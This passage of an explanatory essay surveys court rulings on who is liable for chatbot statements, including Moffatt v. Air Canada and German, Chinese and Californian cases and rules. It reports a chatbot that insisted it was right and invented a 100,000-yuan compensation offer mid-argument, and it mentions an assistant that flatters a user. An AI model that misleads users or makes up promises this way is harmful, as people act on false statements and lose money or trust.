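Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of their ticket being issued. Its answer linked to a page that said they couldn't. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but did not get the refund.

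In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the price paid and the reduced fare, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

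Moffatt won because Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The decision didn't enforce a promise by the chatbot, and it doesn't depend on whether the chatbot had beliefs or intentions, so people who hold any of the three views can accept the result.

In a German case, a chatbot on a cosmetic practice's website falsely told visitors that the two doctors who ran the practice were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot was a statistical machine that worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so no human decision lay behind its answers. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused to treat the chatbot as a third party and banned the false claims. The court accepted that nobody had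 decided on each answer, but the company had decided to run the chatbot and could control it. After the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers with an extra instruction and a keyword filter. The court saw the chatbot as a technical tool the company used to speak to its customers, so the company was responsible for the chatbot's answers even if a statistical machine produced them. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

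On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that accompany its search results (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that its AI merely conveys what other people have written, like an ordinary search engine (Prindle Institute, 2026). The court disagreed for three reasons: the summaries are worded differently from their sources, they contained claims that appeared in no source, and treating them like search results would leave the victims without a remedy (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*). The court issued an interim injunction, and Google was reportedly set to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

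Unlike these cases, a Chinese case depended on a chatbot's promise to do something. In June 2025, a Mr Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the campuses. When he objected, it said that it was still right and that he would receive 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it said it had made a mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

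Liang lost. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court held that an AI system can't make a legally binding declaration, because Chinese law doesn't recognise it as a person. The words weren't the company's declaration either, since the company hadn't used the chatbot to convey any such offer. The court also thought that Liang couldn't reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, add that there was no evidence the company had ever indicated it would be bound by the chatbot's output. Liang's separate claim that the false information had harmed him also failed, because the company had taken reasonable precautions and he hadn't proved any loss.

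Moffatt and Liang both acted on a chatbot's false statement, but Moffatt's reliance was far more reasonable. An airline's website is a natural place to learn the airline's refund policy, whereas Liang's general-purpose chatbot had made up an offer of money in the middle of an argument. A bank's chatbot offering a customer of the bank compensation for a late transfer would fall somewhere between the two.

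Courts have also given different weight to warnings that AI makes mistakes. The Hangzhou court counted the company's prominent warnings in its favour. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the Munich court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. The facts partly explain this difference, because a warning to users does little for a publisher whom the summary has accused of running a scam. But the Hamm case concerned potential customers, and the court still rejected the argument that people know not to believe chatbots. It thought that many of them trust a computer's answer more because they expect machines to make fewer mistakes than people. The Prindle Institute similarly argues that a friend who tells us something false still owes us an apology, even if he reminded us that he might be wrong.

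Legislators have begun to settle part of this question. AB 316, a California law passed in 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether others share the blame. Under guidance that China's Supreme People's Court issued to the country's courts in September 2026, the AI system itself bears no responsibility, and the people and companies involved are normally liable only if they were at fault (Zhao, *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*). In June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no US ruling like those in Hamm and British Columbia. The next month, a court refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google over its AI's statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

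Legal liability gives a company a reason to make its chatbot accurate, much as the wish for profits gives Baier's shopkeeper a reason to guard against poison. In her terms, a customer who counts on that reason is relying on the company without necessarily trusting it. These rulings would probably give the novelist little help, because they concern false statements about fares, qualifications and scams, while "a triumph" is an opinion. She would be better off if the company promised in its own name that its assistant wouldn't flatter her, and published the tests behind that promise. The promise would be a sign that the company had agreed to be bound, which the Hangzhou court looked for and didn't find in its case.
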